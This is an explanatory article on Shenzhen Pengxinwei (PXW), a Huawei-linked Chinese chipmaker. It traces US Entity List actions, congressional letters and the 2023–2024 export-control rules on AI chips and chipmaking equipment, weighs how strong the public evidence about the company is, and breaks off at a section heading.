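# Shenzhen Pengxinwei (PXW) and the US debate over AI-chip export controls

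## What is PXW, and why did the United States blacklist it?

Shenzhen Pengxinwei IC Manufacturing (PXW) is a Chinese chipmaker founded in 2021 by an investment company of the Shenzhen city government. Journalists, industry analysts and members of Congress describe it as a supplier for Huawei, which is also based in Shenzhen and makes telecoms equipment, phones and artificial intelligence (AI) chips. In December 2022 the United States put PXW on the Entity List, a register of organisations that may receive goods under US export rules only with a licence. Over the next three years, PXW became a standard example in the Washington debate over whether restricting firms one by one can stop China from making its own AI chips.

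There is little public information about PXW. Much of it comes from unnamed sources, satellite photographs and analysts' estimates, and the accounts conflict even on what the company makes.

### Chipmaking and Huawei's lost suppliers

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down films of material, print circuit patterns on them with light (lithography), etch the patterns in and inspect the result, repeating the cycle many times. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips that other companies design. Huawei designs its own chips and has depended on foundries to make them.

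Engineers sort chip manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes, with labels such as 28, 14 or 7 nanometres (nm). The labels no longer correspond to any one physical dimension, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. A 28 nm process is good enough for many car, radio and household chips. US rules classify logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, as advanced-node chips if they are made at roughly 16/14 nm or below. The US government wants to keep China from making these advanced chips.

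AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are on the advanced side of that line. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the 910B, one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, on a 7 nm-class process. A plant therefore has little to do with the AI contest if it stays at 28 nm, but could matter a good deal if it reaches 7 nm.

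Huawei's supply problem began in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put the company and 70 affiliates on the Entity List. A second round followed in August 2020. By then the department was using a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule affected the big foundries because they all rely on American machines and software. Huawei lost its supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and much of its access to chip-design software, according to Wallstreetcn's history of the company's AI chips, *华为AI芯片来时的路* (2026). Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, say the controls on Huawei and SMIC in that period were meant to stop the two companies from designing and making chips more advanced than 10 nm, and from producing 5G chips.

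On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended export controls from particular companies to China as a whole. The official purpose, quoted in a 2023 SemiAnalysis article, was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and to develop AI and supercomputers for uses contrary to US security, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons design and mass surveillance. Patel and colleagues describe two layers of controls. Country-wide restrictions cover a small number of the most sophisticated machines, while stricter controls apply to selected fabs, either because of what the fab makes (an end-use control) or because it is on the Entity List. US citizens and residents also may not service restricted equipment.

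The end-use control has a gap because it depends on what a company says its fab produces. A plant declaring 28 nm chips, which PXW planned to start with, could keep buying most American machines, including many that also work for a finer process.

### The startup in Longgang

Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which the city government owns, set up PXW in the Longgang district in June 2021, according to Asia Times (2022). Some outlets call the company Pengxin Micro, because the "wei" in Pengxinwei is Mandarin for "micro", and the US government calls it PXW Semiconductor Manufactory.

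City money does not by itself point to Huawei, because the same investment group also agreed to fund a new SMIC fab in Shenzhen three months before PXW was founded. Shenzhen Daily's *SMIC teams up with SZ to build US$2.35b chip foundry* (2021) reported that the US$2.35 billion project would produce 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes. A more direct link is Zhou Jin, PXW's chief executive and legal representative in 2022, who had been chief financial officer of Huawei Marine Networks, a submarine-cable business in which Huawei held 51 per cent until it sold its stake. On its website, PXW said it intended to serve the electric vehicle, AI and telecoms markets in the region around Shenzhen. It also said that the city had certified it in April 2022 as one of the year's most important industrial projects, according to Asia Times.

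PXW was little known outside China until Bloomberg wrote about it on 6 October 2022, one day before the new US rules. The story, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard also carried, cited public records and satellite photos showing that a former Huawei executive ran PXW and that it was building close to Huawei's headquarters. All the information about the commercial relationship came from anonymous sources. They said that Huawei was supporting the startup, that PXW had ordered chipmaking equipment, some of it from foreign suppliers, and that Huawei would probably buy most or all of the output. Only one person gave the delivery date, which was as early as the first half of 2023.

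PXW reportedly planned to begin with 28 nm chips in 2025, then move to 14 nm and eventually 7 nm. Huawei declined to comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, told Bloomberg it knew of PXW and its alleged Huawei connections, but would not say whether it had licensed any equipment for the plant.

Some doubted that the plan was credible. *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?*, an article published that same month in the telecoms trade publication Light Reading, noted that many Chinese chipmakers still found 14 nm and 7 nm production hard, and that nobody had explained how PXW would get the machines for it. The article also cited Wuhan Hongxin, a state-backed chip venture that had spent $19 billion without making any wafers. Huawei had other options too, with investments in around 40 Chinese chip companies.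 On this view, PXW was one option among many and had a fair chance of failing. Even so, 14 nm chips would have been good enough for many of the networking components that Huawei's core business needed.

### What does PXW make?

Bloomberg described PXW as a future maker of advanced logic chips, and later analysts have mostly done the same. Patel and colleagues call PXW an "advanced logic producer" in a passage about satellite images of its site. The images show buildings, but they cannot show what process runs inside or whether one runs at all.

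In May 2025, *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, an article by Tsai and Li in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, relayed bolder Korean media reports that PXW has two production fabs, is the largest of a group of Huawei-linked chipmakers, and is among five of them "reportedly capable" of processes below 7 nm. The sources were unnamed industry insiders, who gave no production figures. The claim about processes below 7 nm is also weak evidence of PXW's ability because the five include SwaySure, which concentrates on memory chips, and SiEn, a Qingdao company that makes microcontrollers and power chips on much older processes.

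Press reports of a 2023 industry presentation on Huawei's fabs give a much more modest picture. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* describes PXW's fab as specialising in image sensors and radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. It says the plants in the network could make only commodity chips that Huawei could no longer buy freely, not advanced processors for phones, PCs or servers.

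When the US listed PXW, Lin's DIGITIMES article *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC* described it as a company that procures chipmaking equipment and materials. Citing unnamed sources, Lin also reported that a senior Huawei executive was secretly directing PXW's management. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) instead counts PXW among three "obscure yet strategically vital wafer foundries".

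These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company fitting out its first plant does little except buy machines and materials, which would explain what Lin's sources saw in 2022. Image sensors and radio chips would suit a fab starting at 28 nm, and advanced logic was always planned for a later stage. This is a guess, and no source with direct knowledge of the plant has confirmed it.

There is no public evidence that PXW has produced any chips. Its planned start date of 2025 has passed, and no report in English or Chinese appears to document a PXW chip, a count of finished wafers or a paying customer. The evidence suggests that SMIC makes Huawei's advanced chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, Huawei outsourced all of its high-volume chip production to SMIC while still building its own fabs. In a 2026 teardown,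 SemiAnalysis identified Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor as a product of SMIC's N+3 process, which it called the most advanced in China. TMTPost's July 2026 article *华为43%，寒武11%* says that Huawei takes 43 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, and that some fifteen Chinese AI-chip companies are crowding onto the same production line.

This evidence makes it unlikely that PXW had become a large source of advanced chips by the middle of 2026, since Huawei would then have had less reason to take so much of SMIC's scarce capacity. PXW may still be operating, because a fab making radio chips at 28 nm could supply Huawei for years without an outsider noticing, and trial production leaves few traces. Huawei has rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed fabs, according to it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*.

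### The senators' letter

Before PXW's plant had produced any chips, Representative Michael McCaul, then the lead Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Bloomberg story. He complained that BIS seemingly knew of the plant and had yet to take significant action. In a statement the committee published as *McCaul Responds to Discovery of Secretive Chip Startup*, he described the case as a test of whether export controls could stay ahead of evasion or would always trail behind it.

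On 13 October 2022, five Republican senators, Tom Cotton, Bill Hagerty, Marsha Blackburn, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio, wrote to President Biden. Their letter (Cotton, Hagerty and colleagues, 2022) relied on Bloomberg for the facts about the plant but used stronger wording. Bloomberg's story opened with a startup that Huawei was supporting, while the senators wrote of "Huawei's attempt to build" the foundry.

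They argued that Huawei could go back to pursuing control of the 5G market if its base stations had a secure source of 14 nm and 7 nm chips, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use that position to extend economic espionage and repression. They did not mention AI, and they brought up the rules on AI chips that the administration had issued six days earlier only to say that it defied logic to work on them while leaving PXW alone.

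The senators called the Commerce Department's apparent inaction "a dereliction of duty." They said it had not put PXW on the Entity List or added it to the Huawei affiliates that the foreign direct product rule covers. As far as they could tell, it had also not sent any "informed" letters, in which BIS orders a particular supplier to stop shipping to a particular customer. They asked Biden to blacklist PXW immediately.

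### The December 2022 listing

BIS blacklisted PXW nine weeks later, as one of 36 organisations in a rule that it announced on 15 December 2022 and put into force the next day. There is no public evidence that the senators' letter prompted the decision, and BIS had told Bloomberg in October that it already knew about the company.

A committee chaired by the Department of Commerce decides who goes on the Entity List. Its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one. To add an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee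 does not have to publish those facts, and BIS does not have to invite public comment before adding an organisation.

The committee listed PXW under the risk clause. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) accuses the company of no past violation but cites a significant risk of future involvement, based on information that PXW "represents a risk of diversion to a party on the BIS Entity List". In export control, diversion usually means that a buyer passes restricted goods on to someone else. The agency's press statement, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), refers more specifically to items that the listed companies themselves produce. The worry was therefore at least as much about PXW's future chips reaching a blacklisted customer as about American machines leaving its plant.

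BIS did not name that customer in the rule. In the next paragraph, it listed Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest memory-chip maker, and two related companies on nearly identical grounds, but there it named Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. It gave no reason for the difference. The press immediately named Huawei as PXW's customer. A Bloomberg report in The Japan Times identified the listed company as the Pengxinwei of the October story and repeated that Huawei was its expected buyer, and Lin cited sources who said BIS listed both PXW and YMTC because they belonged to Huawei's supply chain. This explanation is very probably right, but it comes from journalists and their sources, not from the official text.

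AI does not appear in PXW's paragraph either, though it does elsewhere in the same rule. BIS listed 21 other organisations, many of them units of the AI-chip designer Cambricon, as major AI-chip developers, manufacturers and sellers with close ties to bodies that support the Chinese military. It gave those 21 a harsher listing than PXW's, adding a foreign direct product rule that also restricts what they can obtain from factories outside the United States.

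PXW received the ordinary form of listing, so suppliers now needed a licence for every item subject to US export rules, whatever process node it was for. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to approve. American machines for 28 nm production, which had not needed a licence before, were now covered. Goods already on their way on 16 December could still be delivered, but if Bloomberg's source was right about the delivery date, PXW's main equipment had not yet shipped.

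Patel and colleagues explain that the listing covered foreign-made tools only if more than 25 per cent of their content came from the United States. They also note that Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the most important toolmakers, had not adopted lists matching the Entity List. BIS did not apply a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment to PXW until December 2024, when it added a Footnote 5 designation to the company's entry.

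## Why did members of Congress ask for wider sanctions after PXW was listed?

In August 2023, eight months after PXW's listing, Bloomberg reported on a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the largest trade group for chipmakers. In it, the SIA said Huawei had acquired at least two chip plants and was building at least three more, with an estimated $30 billion from the governments in Beijing and Shenzhen. PXW was among the companies involved. The SIA's members include the chipmakers Samsung, TSMC and Intel, as well as the Dutch lithography company ASML, which sells machines for making chips, according to Mobile World Live.

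Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei had acquired plants from Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, and from SiEn in Qingdao, and was helping PXW and another Shenzhen company, Pensun, to build theirs. SwaySure, a state-backed memory company in Shenzhen, would also supply Huawei. Analysts sometimes use the term "shadow fab" for a plant that allegedly serves Huawei while another company owns or runs it. The arrangement is attractive because a company outside the Entity List can buy most American chipmaking equipment without a licence. PXW and Fujian Jinhua were already on the list, so the concern in Washington was mainly about the other companies.

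The SIA's presentation added less new evidence than the headlines implied. According to Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*, the SIA said several media outlets had reported these developments months before it "highlighted these news items" at a meeting on market trends. Sources also disagree about which years the $30 billion covers. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, spreads it over the years since 2021, whereas Patel and colleagues assign all of it to 2023.

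Huawei did not immediately comment. In August, a BIS spokesperson told Fox Business that, given the severe restrictions on "Huawei, Fujian Jinhua, PXW and others", it was no surprise that the companies had sought state money to develop their own technology. In December 2023, after Bloomberg published a longer investigation, Huawei denied the report and said it had received no subsidies to build a factory, according to Brecher (2023), in *Huawei receives billions for chip production*.

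### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, six days after the Bloomberg story and while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Huawei designed the phone's main processor, and SMIC made it on a 7 nm process, which is more advanced than the 10 nm limit that US controls were meant to enforce. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

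CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* traces much of the failure to the wording of SMIC's own Entity List entry. From December 2020, BIS presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and considered everything else case by case. Very few machines meet that test. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its equipment when it moves between neighbouring process nodes. Suppliers could truthfully tell BIS that a machine also worked for older chips, and BIS often approved the sale. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

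The phone was therefore a poor test of stricter listings such as PXW's. It also provides no evidence about PXW's plant, because SMIC had been developing the process since at least early 2020, before PXW existed. But it changed the politics, because critics of BIS had until then been warning about chips that Huawei might one day obtain, and now anyone could buy a phone containing one. The CSIS analysts cautioned against concluding that the controls were useless. They wrote that no 7 nm fab ran without American technology, and that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment such a fab needs.

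### The letters of autumn 2023

On 14 September 2023, ten House Republicans, nearly all of them chairs of committees or subcommittees, wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. Their letter, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) website, made seven demands:

- create a sanctions authority for Chinese companies that flout technology controls, and use it to impose full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC
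- bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose security risks
- put Huawei, SMIC and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List with a foreign direct product rule
- refuse all licences for Huawei, its subsidiaries and spin-offs such as the phone maker Honor
- refuse all licences for SMIC, whatever the process node
- revoke the licences that both companies' suppliers already held
- bring criminal charges against executives of both companies

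The fifth demand would have put SMIC on much the same terms as PXW. The third, though broadly worded, would probably have missed the shadow fabs, because on paper the Shenzhen plants belong to the city and are not Huawei subsidiaries. The signatories also said the reports about the phone suggested a violation of US rules. The CSIS analysts agreed that the circumstances were suspicious but thought it much less obvious that anyone had broken the law, because SMIC could buy so much equipment legally.

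Senator Marco Rubio, who had signed the 2022 letter about PXW, wrote to Raimondo on the same day. Rubio (2023) asked her to blacklist Huawei's "principal Chinese suppliers other than SMIC", which would cover suppliers regardless of who owned them. He was more cautious than the House members about the phone, and acknowledged that Huawei and SMIC might have relied on uneconomical processes or on stockpiled or smuggled foreign chips.

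Three weeks later, on 6 October, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairs of the House committees on foreign affairs and on competition with China, took their complaint to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. They argued that the controls were sound but the officials running them were at fault. Their letter, also published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), had four demands. They wanted BIS to update and finalise the October 2022 rules, and the government to impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, cutting them off from US technology and the US financial system. They also wanted BIS to require licences for cloud computing, so that Chinese companies could not rent the computing power they were unable to buy. The last demand concerned the Unverified List. BIS's own rule is that a company moves from that list to the Entity List if it has not undergone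 an end-use check within 60 days, but the chairmen said that BIS kept granting exemptions.

AI was more prominent in this letter than in the senators' 2022 letter. McCaul and Gallagher wrote that progress in large language models since October 2022 had heightened their security concerns, especially about China's cyber capabilities.

The two House letters and Rubio's letter all use SMIC as their example and do not mention PXW. That made sense in 2023, because SMIC was making 7 nm chips and PXW had not made anything that outsiders could examine.

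### The bipartisan letter of October 2024

PXW came up again in the debate a year later. Earlier in 2024, the Biden administration was already considering blacklisting four other Chinese chip companies (SiEn, SwaySure, Pensun and the memory maker CXMT), according to unnamed people cited in *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post.

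On 16 October 2024, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Raimondo, asking her to stop Huawei from using American equipment to make its own chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). Moolenaar, a Republican, had succeeded Gallagher as chair of the House committee on competition with China, and Krishnamoorthi was its senior Democrat. They named Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn as apparent members of a "clandestine chip network". The accompanying press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Urge Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), said more explicitly that it was time to consider adding PXW's sister companies to the Entity List.

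The members of Congress began with BIS's reason for listing PXW, which was the risk of diversion to a company already on the Entity List. They wrote that PXW's state investor, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, also controls SwaySure and Pengxinxu. They added that former Huawei executives run SwaySure, which works with Huawei on research and supply chains. They concluded that it "stands to reason" that the sister firms carry the same risk.

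They quoted the BIS notice accurately. But BIS did not publish its evidence, so nobody outside the government knows what persuaded the officials. Their reasoning also applies to similar companies if it was based on who owned and managed PXW, but it may not if it was based on intelligence about a particular supply agreement.

The letter's claim about ownership is probably right but poorly sourced. It cites a page on CSDN, a blogging site for programmers, as evidence that "PRC media" had called the three companies pillars of Shenzhen's chip programme. Better sources existed. Clarke had written in *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* that Shenzhen's local authority was thought to own all or most of each company. Hmaidi, relying on Bloomberg, reported that the investment group had put money into three manufacturers for the different classes of chip that Huawei needs.

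Having the same owner is still weak evidence that companies have the same customer. In Shenzhen Major Industrial Investment Group's 2021 annual report (*2021年度报告*), the chairman describes a citywide mission to build up the chip industry and master technologies that foreign countries could withhold. Companies owned by the group are part of the same industrial policy, but they do not necessarily all work for Huawei.

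The letter makes the personnel claim only about SwaySure, and the claim is poorly sourced. Its footnote cites two pages on Baidu, the Chinese internet company. One is a forum post about a patent application by Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other is a question-and-answer page about whether SwaySure is related to Huawei. The same two pages are the only support for the alleged collaboration on research and supply chains. Another footnote cites an article whose headline links SwaySure to a former TSMC plant manager and a former president of Elpida, a Japanese memory company. Former Huawei executives could well work at SwaySure too, but these sources do not establish it.

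The letter also cites more substantial reporting, published by Bloomberg in October 2023. Bloomberg found that a Taiwanese supplier, Cica-Huntek, advertised on its website that it had won contracts to build chemical supply systems for PXW and Pensun. Cica-Huntek deleted the reference when reporters asked about it, according to OODA Loop. Pensun is relevant because, according to DIGITIMES, it used to be called Pengxinxu. The contracts are good evidence that both firms were equipping real plants, but they don't show who would buy the chips. Cica-Huntek and the three other Taiwanese companies in the story denied wrongdoing, TechCentral reported.

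The first footnote cites the August 2024 edition of Hmaidi's brief for MERICS, a German research institute on China. The text of the April edition names neither PXW nor its sister firms. Hmaidi cites Tom's Hardware and a German news site for the statement that Huawei was building or supporting five fabs. Both were covering Bloomberg's story about the SIA presentation, and the SIA had said it was only passing on earlier news. The apparent agreement between a trade group, a research institute and several news outlets may go back to a small number of Bloomberg investigations.

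The sister-firm argument does not apply to SiEn. The letter lists it based on Bloomberg's reporting, without claiming that it shares PXW's owner or employs former Huawei managers. Yet SiEn may be the most relevant of the three firms to advanced logic chips. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that a Huawei task force had supported SiEn for two years, and that the company was test-producing 14 nm chips and hoped to reach 7 nm.

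The letter's only direct link to AI is a remark that SwaySure is reportedly developing advanced memory for it. The source is a June 2022 article, published before the plant had begun trial production. Tom's Hardware, describing the SIA presentation, says SwaySure's chips were for cars, consumer electronics and wearable devices. Patel and colleagues are much more impressed and credit the company with a new memory design that could relieve a major bottleneck in AI hardware, though the design does not show that SwaySure can manufacture it in volume.

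Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote that, with PXW on the Entity List, Huawei had "likely turned to other firms". But SwaySure was founded in March 2022, nine months before PXW was listed. The companies look more like parts of one plan, each making a different kind of chip, than replacements for a blacklisted fab.

The request could still be reasonable, because the legal standard for a listing is low and officials can draw on classified information. The public evidence on SwaySure and Pengxinxu might meet that standard, but it falls well short of proving that Huawei controls them.

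### Who would pay for wider sanctions?

The two congressmen expected opposition from American equipment makers. They wrote that inaction would "only benefit a small group of American companies" that make chipmaking equipment, at the expense of chipmakers worldwide that could not sell their chips. This claim had some basis. The Commerce Department had reportedly revoked licences for US chip sales to Huawei in May 2024, while Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, more than half of it from American suppliers. But "only" was an overstatement, because inaction would also benefit Huawei, which was why the congressmen wrote the letter, and the Dutch and Japanese companies that sell to the same fabs.

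The equipment makers' main argument was about foreign competition. Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, Democrats from California, where the toolmakers Lam Research and KLA are based, had made the same argument to Estevez two months earlier. Lofgren and Padilla (2024) supported targeted controls but opposed imposing them unilaterally. They said that no ally had a comparable entity list and that allied governments granted licences much more readily. They warned that American companies would lose sales and then have less to spend on research, and that another round of unilateral controls could send some into a "death spiral". They asked BIS to pause new unilateral controls until it could justify them. They also wanted the US government to press its allies to match the American rules, and said they would support tariffs on competing imports if necessary.

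Their best example is Lam, which had a global monopoly on certain machines for etching memory chips until the controls forced it out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC in late 2022. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival already working in YMTC's fab, quickly developed a replacement. The figures for ASML are less persuasive. Its revenue rose 35 per cent between 2022 and 2023, driven by a 161 per cent increase in China. But ASML makes lithography machines and its only competitors are Japanese, so it did not take those sales from an American lithography company. US firms were also at a disadvantage in servicing. Fortune (2024) reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still maintain many machines in China that American engineers could not.

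Patel and colleagues called the "death spiral" claim absurd. They wrote that American toolmakers had near-record revenue, rising profit margins and healthy research budgets in the two years after October 2022, largely because of China. They quoted Applied Materials' chief executive, who said the company had outgrown the market in 2023 even though it estimated that trade rules had shut it out of more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market. They also quoted Lam's finance chief, who said the company's large Chinese memory customer "went away in '23" and other sales had made up for it.

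These figures rule out an immediate collapse but don't settle the argument. Patel and colleagues themselves say that sales exploded partly because Chinese companies were buying ahead of restrictions they expected. Revenue that depends on gaps in the rules is a poor guide to revenue once BIS closed them. A company can also have record sales while losing ground to a rival, which was part of Lofgren and Padilla's complaint.

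The two sides are closer on policy than they sound. Patel and colleagues concede that a unilateral ban is "lose-lose" when a foreign competitor can supply the same tools. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the very cold etching tools needed for the most advanced flash memory, so banning Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market for them. Patel and colleagues expect Chinese manufacturers to take the business for simpler machines regardless of US policy.

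The US and its allies were slow to agree. In the summer of 2024, US officials threatened to directly restrict foreign companies' sales to China. According to The Edge Malaysia (2024), which carried Bloomberg's report on the October letter, allied governments had little interest in meeting the demands of an administration that would leave office in January, and Japan feared Chinese retaliation. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi praised the effort to coordinate but complained that "drawn-out negotiations" were giving Huawei time to stockpile equipment. BIS had to choose between acting alone, which would help foreign toolmakers, and waiting, which would help Huawei.

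According to Asia Financial, the Commerce Department said only that it had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels, much as it had said in August about Lofgren and Padilla's letter. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. Bicheno (2024) predicted in *The US continues to play whack-a-mole with Huawei sanctions* that Raimondo would list the three companies and that others would take their place. On 2 December 2024, BIS listed some of the plants that the committee had wanted listed. Moolenaar welcomed this in a further letter on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) website, but objected to loopholes in the same rules.

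## What did the rules of October 2023 and December 2024 change for PXW and its sister firms?

The October 2023 rules changed little for PXW, which already needed a licence for every item subject to US export controls. They left SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn free to buy most American chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 BIS put those three companies on the Entity List and extended US controls to many foreign-made machines bound for them or for PXW, but it exempted nearly all shipments from Japan and the Netherlands.

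### Items, uses and buyers

US export controls can apply to an item, its use or its buyer. The country-wide restrictions on particular machines and chips apply to the item, and an Entity List entry applies to the buyer. The end-use control covers anything subject to US rules, even a spare part, if the supplier knows it will help make chips in a Chinese plant that produces advanced-node chips.

The end-use control is the hardest for suppliers to follow because they have to judge what happens inside a customer's fab, and having reason to know counts as knowing. They don't have to make that judgement if the government has listed the fab. People who commented on the 2023 rules asked the government to name the fabs that make advanced-node chips, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), one of the two rules issued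 that December.

### October 2023

BIS published two rules on 25 October 2023, one on AI chips and one on chipmaking equipment.

The October 2023 chip rule closed a gap that Nvidia had used. After BIS restricted the company's A100 and H100 accelerators in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The new rule judged chips by their total processing performance and their performance density, which relates performance to the chip's area. It therefore covered both Chinese versions, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains. BIS also required licences for exports to more countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through them.

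None of this applied directly to PXW, which planned to make chips, not buy them. If anything, it made domestic accelerators more valuable to Chinese customers.

The equipment rule added more machines to the country-wide controls, so any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo now needed a licence for them. In practice, this changed almost nothing about PXW's access to American machines, because its 2022 listing already restricted it.

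SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn lost licence-free access to the machines on the expanded list. They could still buy everything else without a licence, unless the supplier knew the plant made advanced-node chips. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a general weakness of controls that name companies one by one, and points to the memory maker CXMT, which as of September 2025 was still unlisted and could buy American equipment.

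### The listings of December 2024

BIS issued two linked rules on 2 December 2024. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations to the list and changed 14 existing entries. Few of the 140 were fabs. The largest group, with 106 names, consisted mainly of companies that supply China's chipmakers with machines, materials, gases and design software. Sixteen organisations received Footnote 5, which subjects them to a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. Nine were new to the list. The seven already on it included PXW, several SMIC companies and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua.

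BIS wrote that it needed the change to "further restrict their ability to obtain foreign-produced items" that could support advanced-node production. It also wrote that the seven companies "have been involved" in activities contrary to US interests, whereas in 2022 it had accused PXW only of posing a risk. The stronger wording may not reflect a new finding about PXW, because it covers all seven companies at once and BIS gave no evidence about any of them. The change required a unanimous vote, so it had broad support inside the government.

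Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn were among ten companies that BIS listed because of Huawei, which it had not named in PXW's 2022 entry. BIS said the ten posed a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced-node chips at home for military modernisation. It did not mention the Shenzhen state investor, so its stated reason differs from the common-ownership argument that the congressional letter of October 2024 made about the same companies. CXMT, the fourth chipmaker that officials had reportedly considered listing, was not among the 140 listed.

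The addresses in the entries are better evidence of the companies' connections than the web pages cited in that letter. SwaySure and Pengxinxu share an office address on floors 54 to 56 of a building in Shenzhen's Longhua district. PXW and SiCarrier, a toolmaker in the same group of ten, both have addresses in the Zhongke Valley industrial park in Longgang. BIS lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as another name for SiCarrier, and Pensun as another name for Pengxinxu, which confirms that Pensun and Pengxinxu are one company. Neighbours do not necessarily have the same customers, but these firms are very probably connected.

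PXW's sister firms Pengxinxu and SwaySure got easier terms than PXW did. BIS presumes denial for everything PXW and SiEn want to buy. For Pengxinxu and SwaySure, it presumes denial only for the more sensitive categories of equipment and decides case by case on the rest. BIS did not explain the difference. SwaySure's reported focus on memory for cars and consumer electronics may be part of the reason, but this is a guess.

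Wuhan Xinxin, another chipmaker that received Footnote 5, got the easiest terms. Suppliers can send it some older equipment without a licence if they notify BIS 45 days ahead and confirm each year that the fab is not using the machines for advanced-node chips.

These three companies had been on the Entity List for nine months, and PXW for much longer, when the Congressional Research Service wrote in a September 2025 report that fabs and other firms tied to Huawei were not on it.

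### Machines made outside the United States

The new foreign direct product rule brings in many more foreign-made machines than the 25 per cent threshold for US content did. It covers most categories of chipmaking equipment, provided that the machine meets one of these conditions:

- it is a direct product of certain US technology or software
- the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is a direct product of such technology or software
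- it contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind

The last condition is easy to meet. According to BIS, American tools are so common in chip fabs that suppliers should presume any chip was made with at least one of them. A foreign-made machine containing a single chip is therefore presumed to fall under US rules if it is going to a Footnote 5 company.

BIS also removed the 25 per cent threshold for this equipment when it contains a US-origin chip, but kept it for other foreign goods. A similar pair of provisions covers the most sensitive machines, those under country-wide control, when they are shipped to any buyer in China.

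However, a machine can fall under US rules without needing a licence. BIS exempted 33 countries from most of the new requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada. It reasoned that their governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the authority to control key equipment themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list.

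Exports from Japan and the Netherlands are almost completely exempt from the Footnote 5 rule. A Japanese company shipping from Japan, or a Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands, needs no US licence under the rule, even if the customer is PXW. The rule applies to exports from these countries only when the exporter has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Even then, it covers only a middle category of "node-agnostic" machines, which fabs use for both older and advanced chips.

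Whether a US licence is needed depends mainly on where the machine is shipped from. The same Japanese company needs one if it ships a node-agnostic machine from a factory in Malaysia, or transfers one to PXW from another customer in China. It can still ship more ordinary equipment from Malaysia without a licence, which an American company cannot do.

BIS relaxed the controls in one respect when it created the node-agnostic category in the same rule. It moved seven types of equipment into the category from the country-wide list because fabs had established uses for them in making older chips. These include some machines for etching deep, narrow holes and some less advanced lithography machines. An unlisted Chinese fab no longer needs a licence for this equipment unless the end-use control applies, but a Footnote 5 company does. This made it more important for BIS to list the right companies.

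The rule also makes a concession to American toolmakers, who had complained of losing sales to foreign rivals. By default, BIS reviews licence applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign machine does the same job as the one that needs a licence. But the terms of a company's own Entity List entry take precedence, so the concession does not help anyone who wants to sell to PXW.

### One etching machine, two buyers

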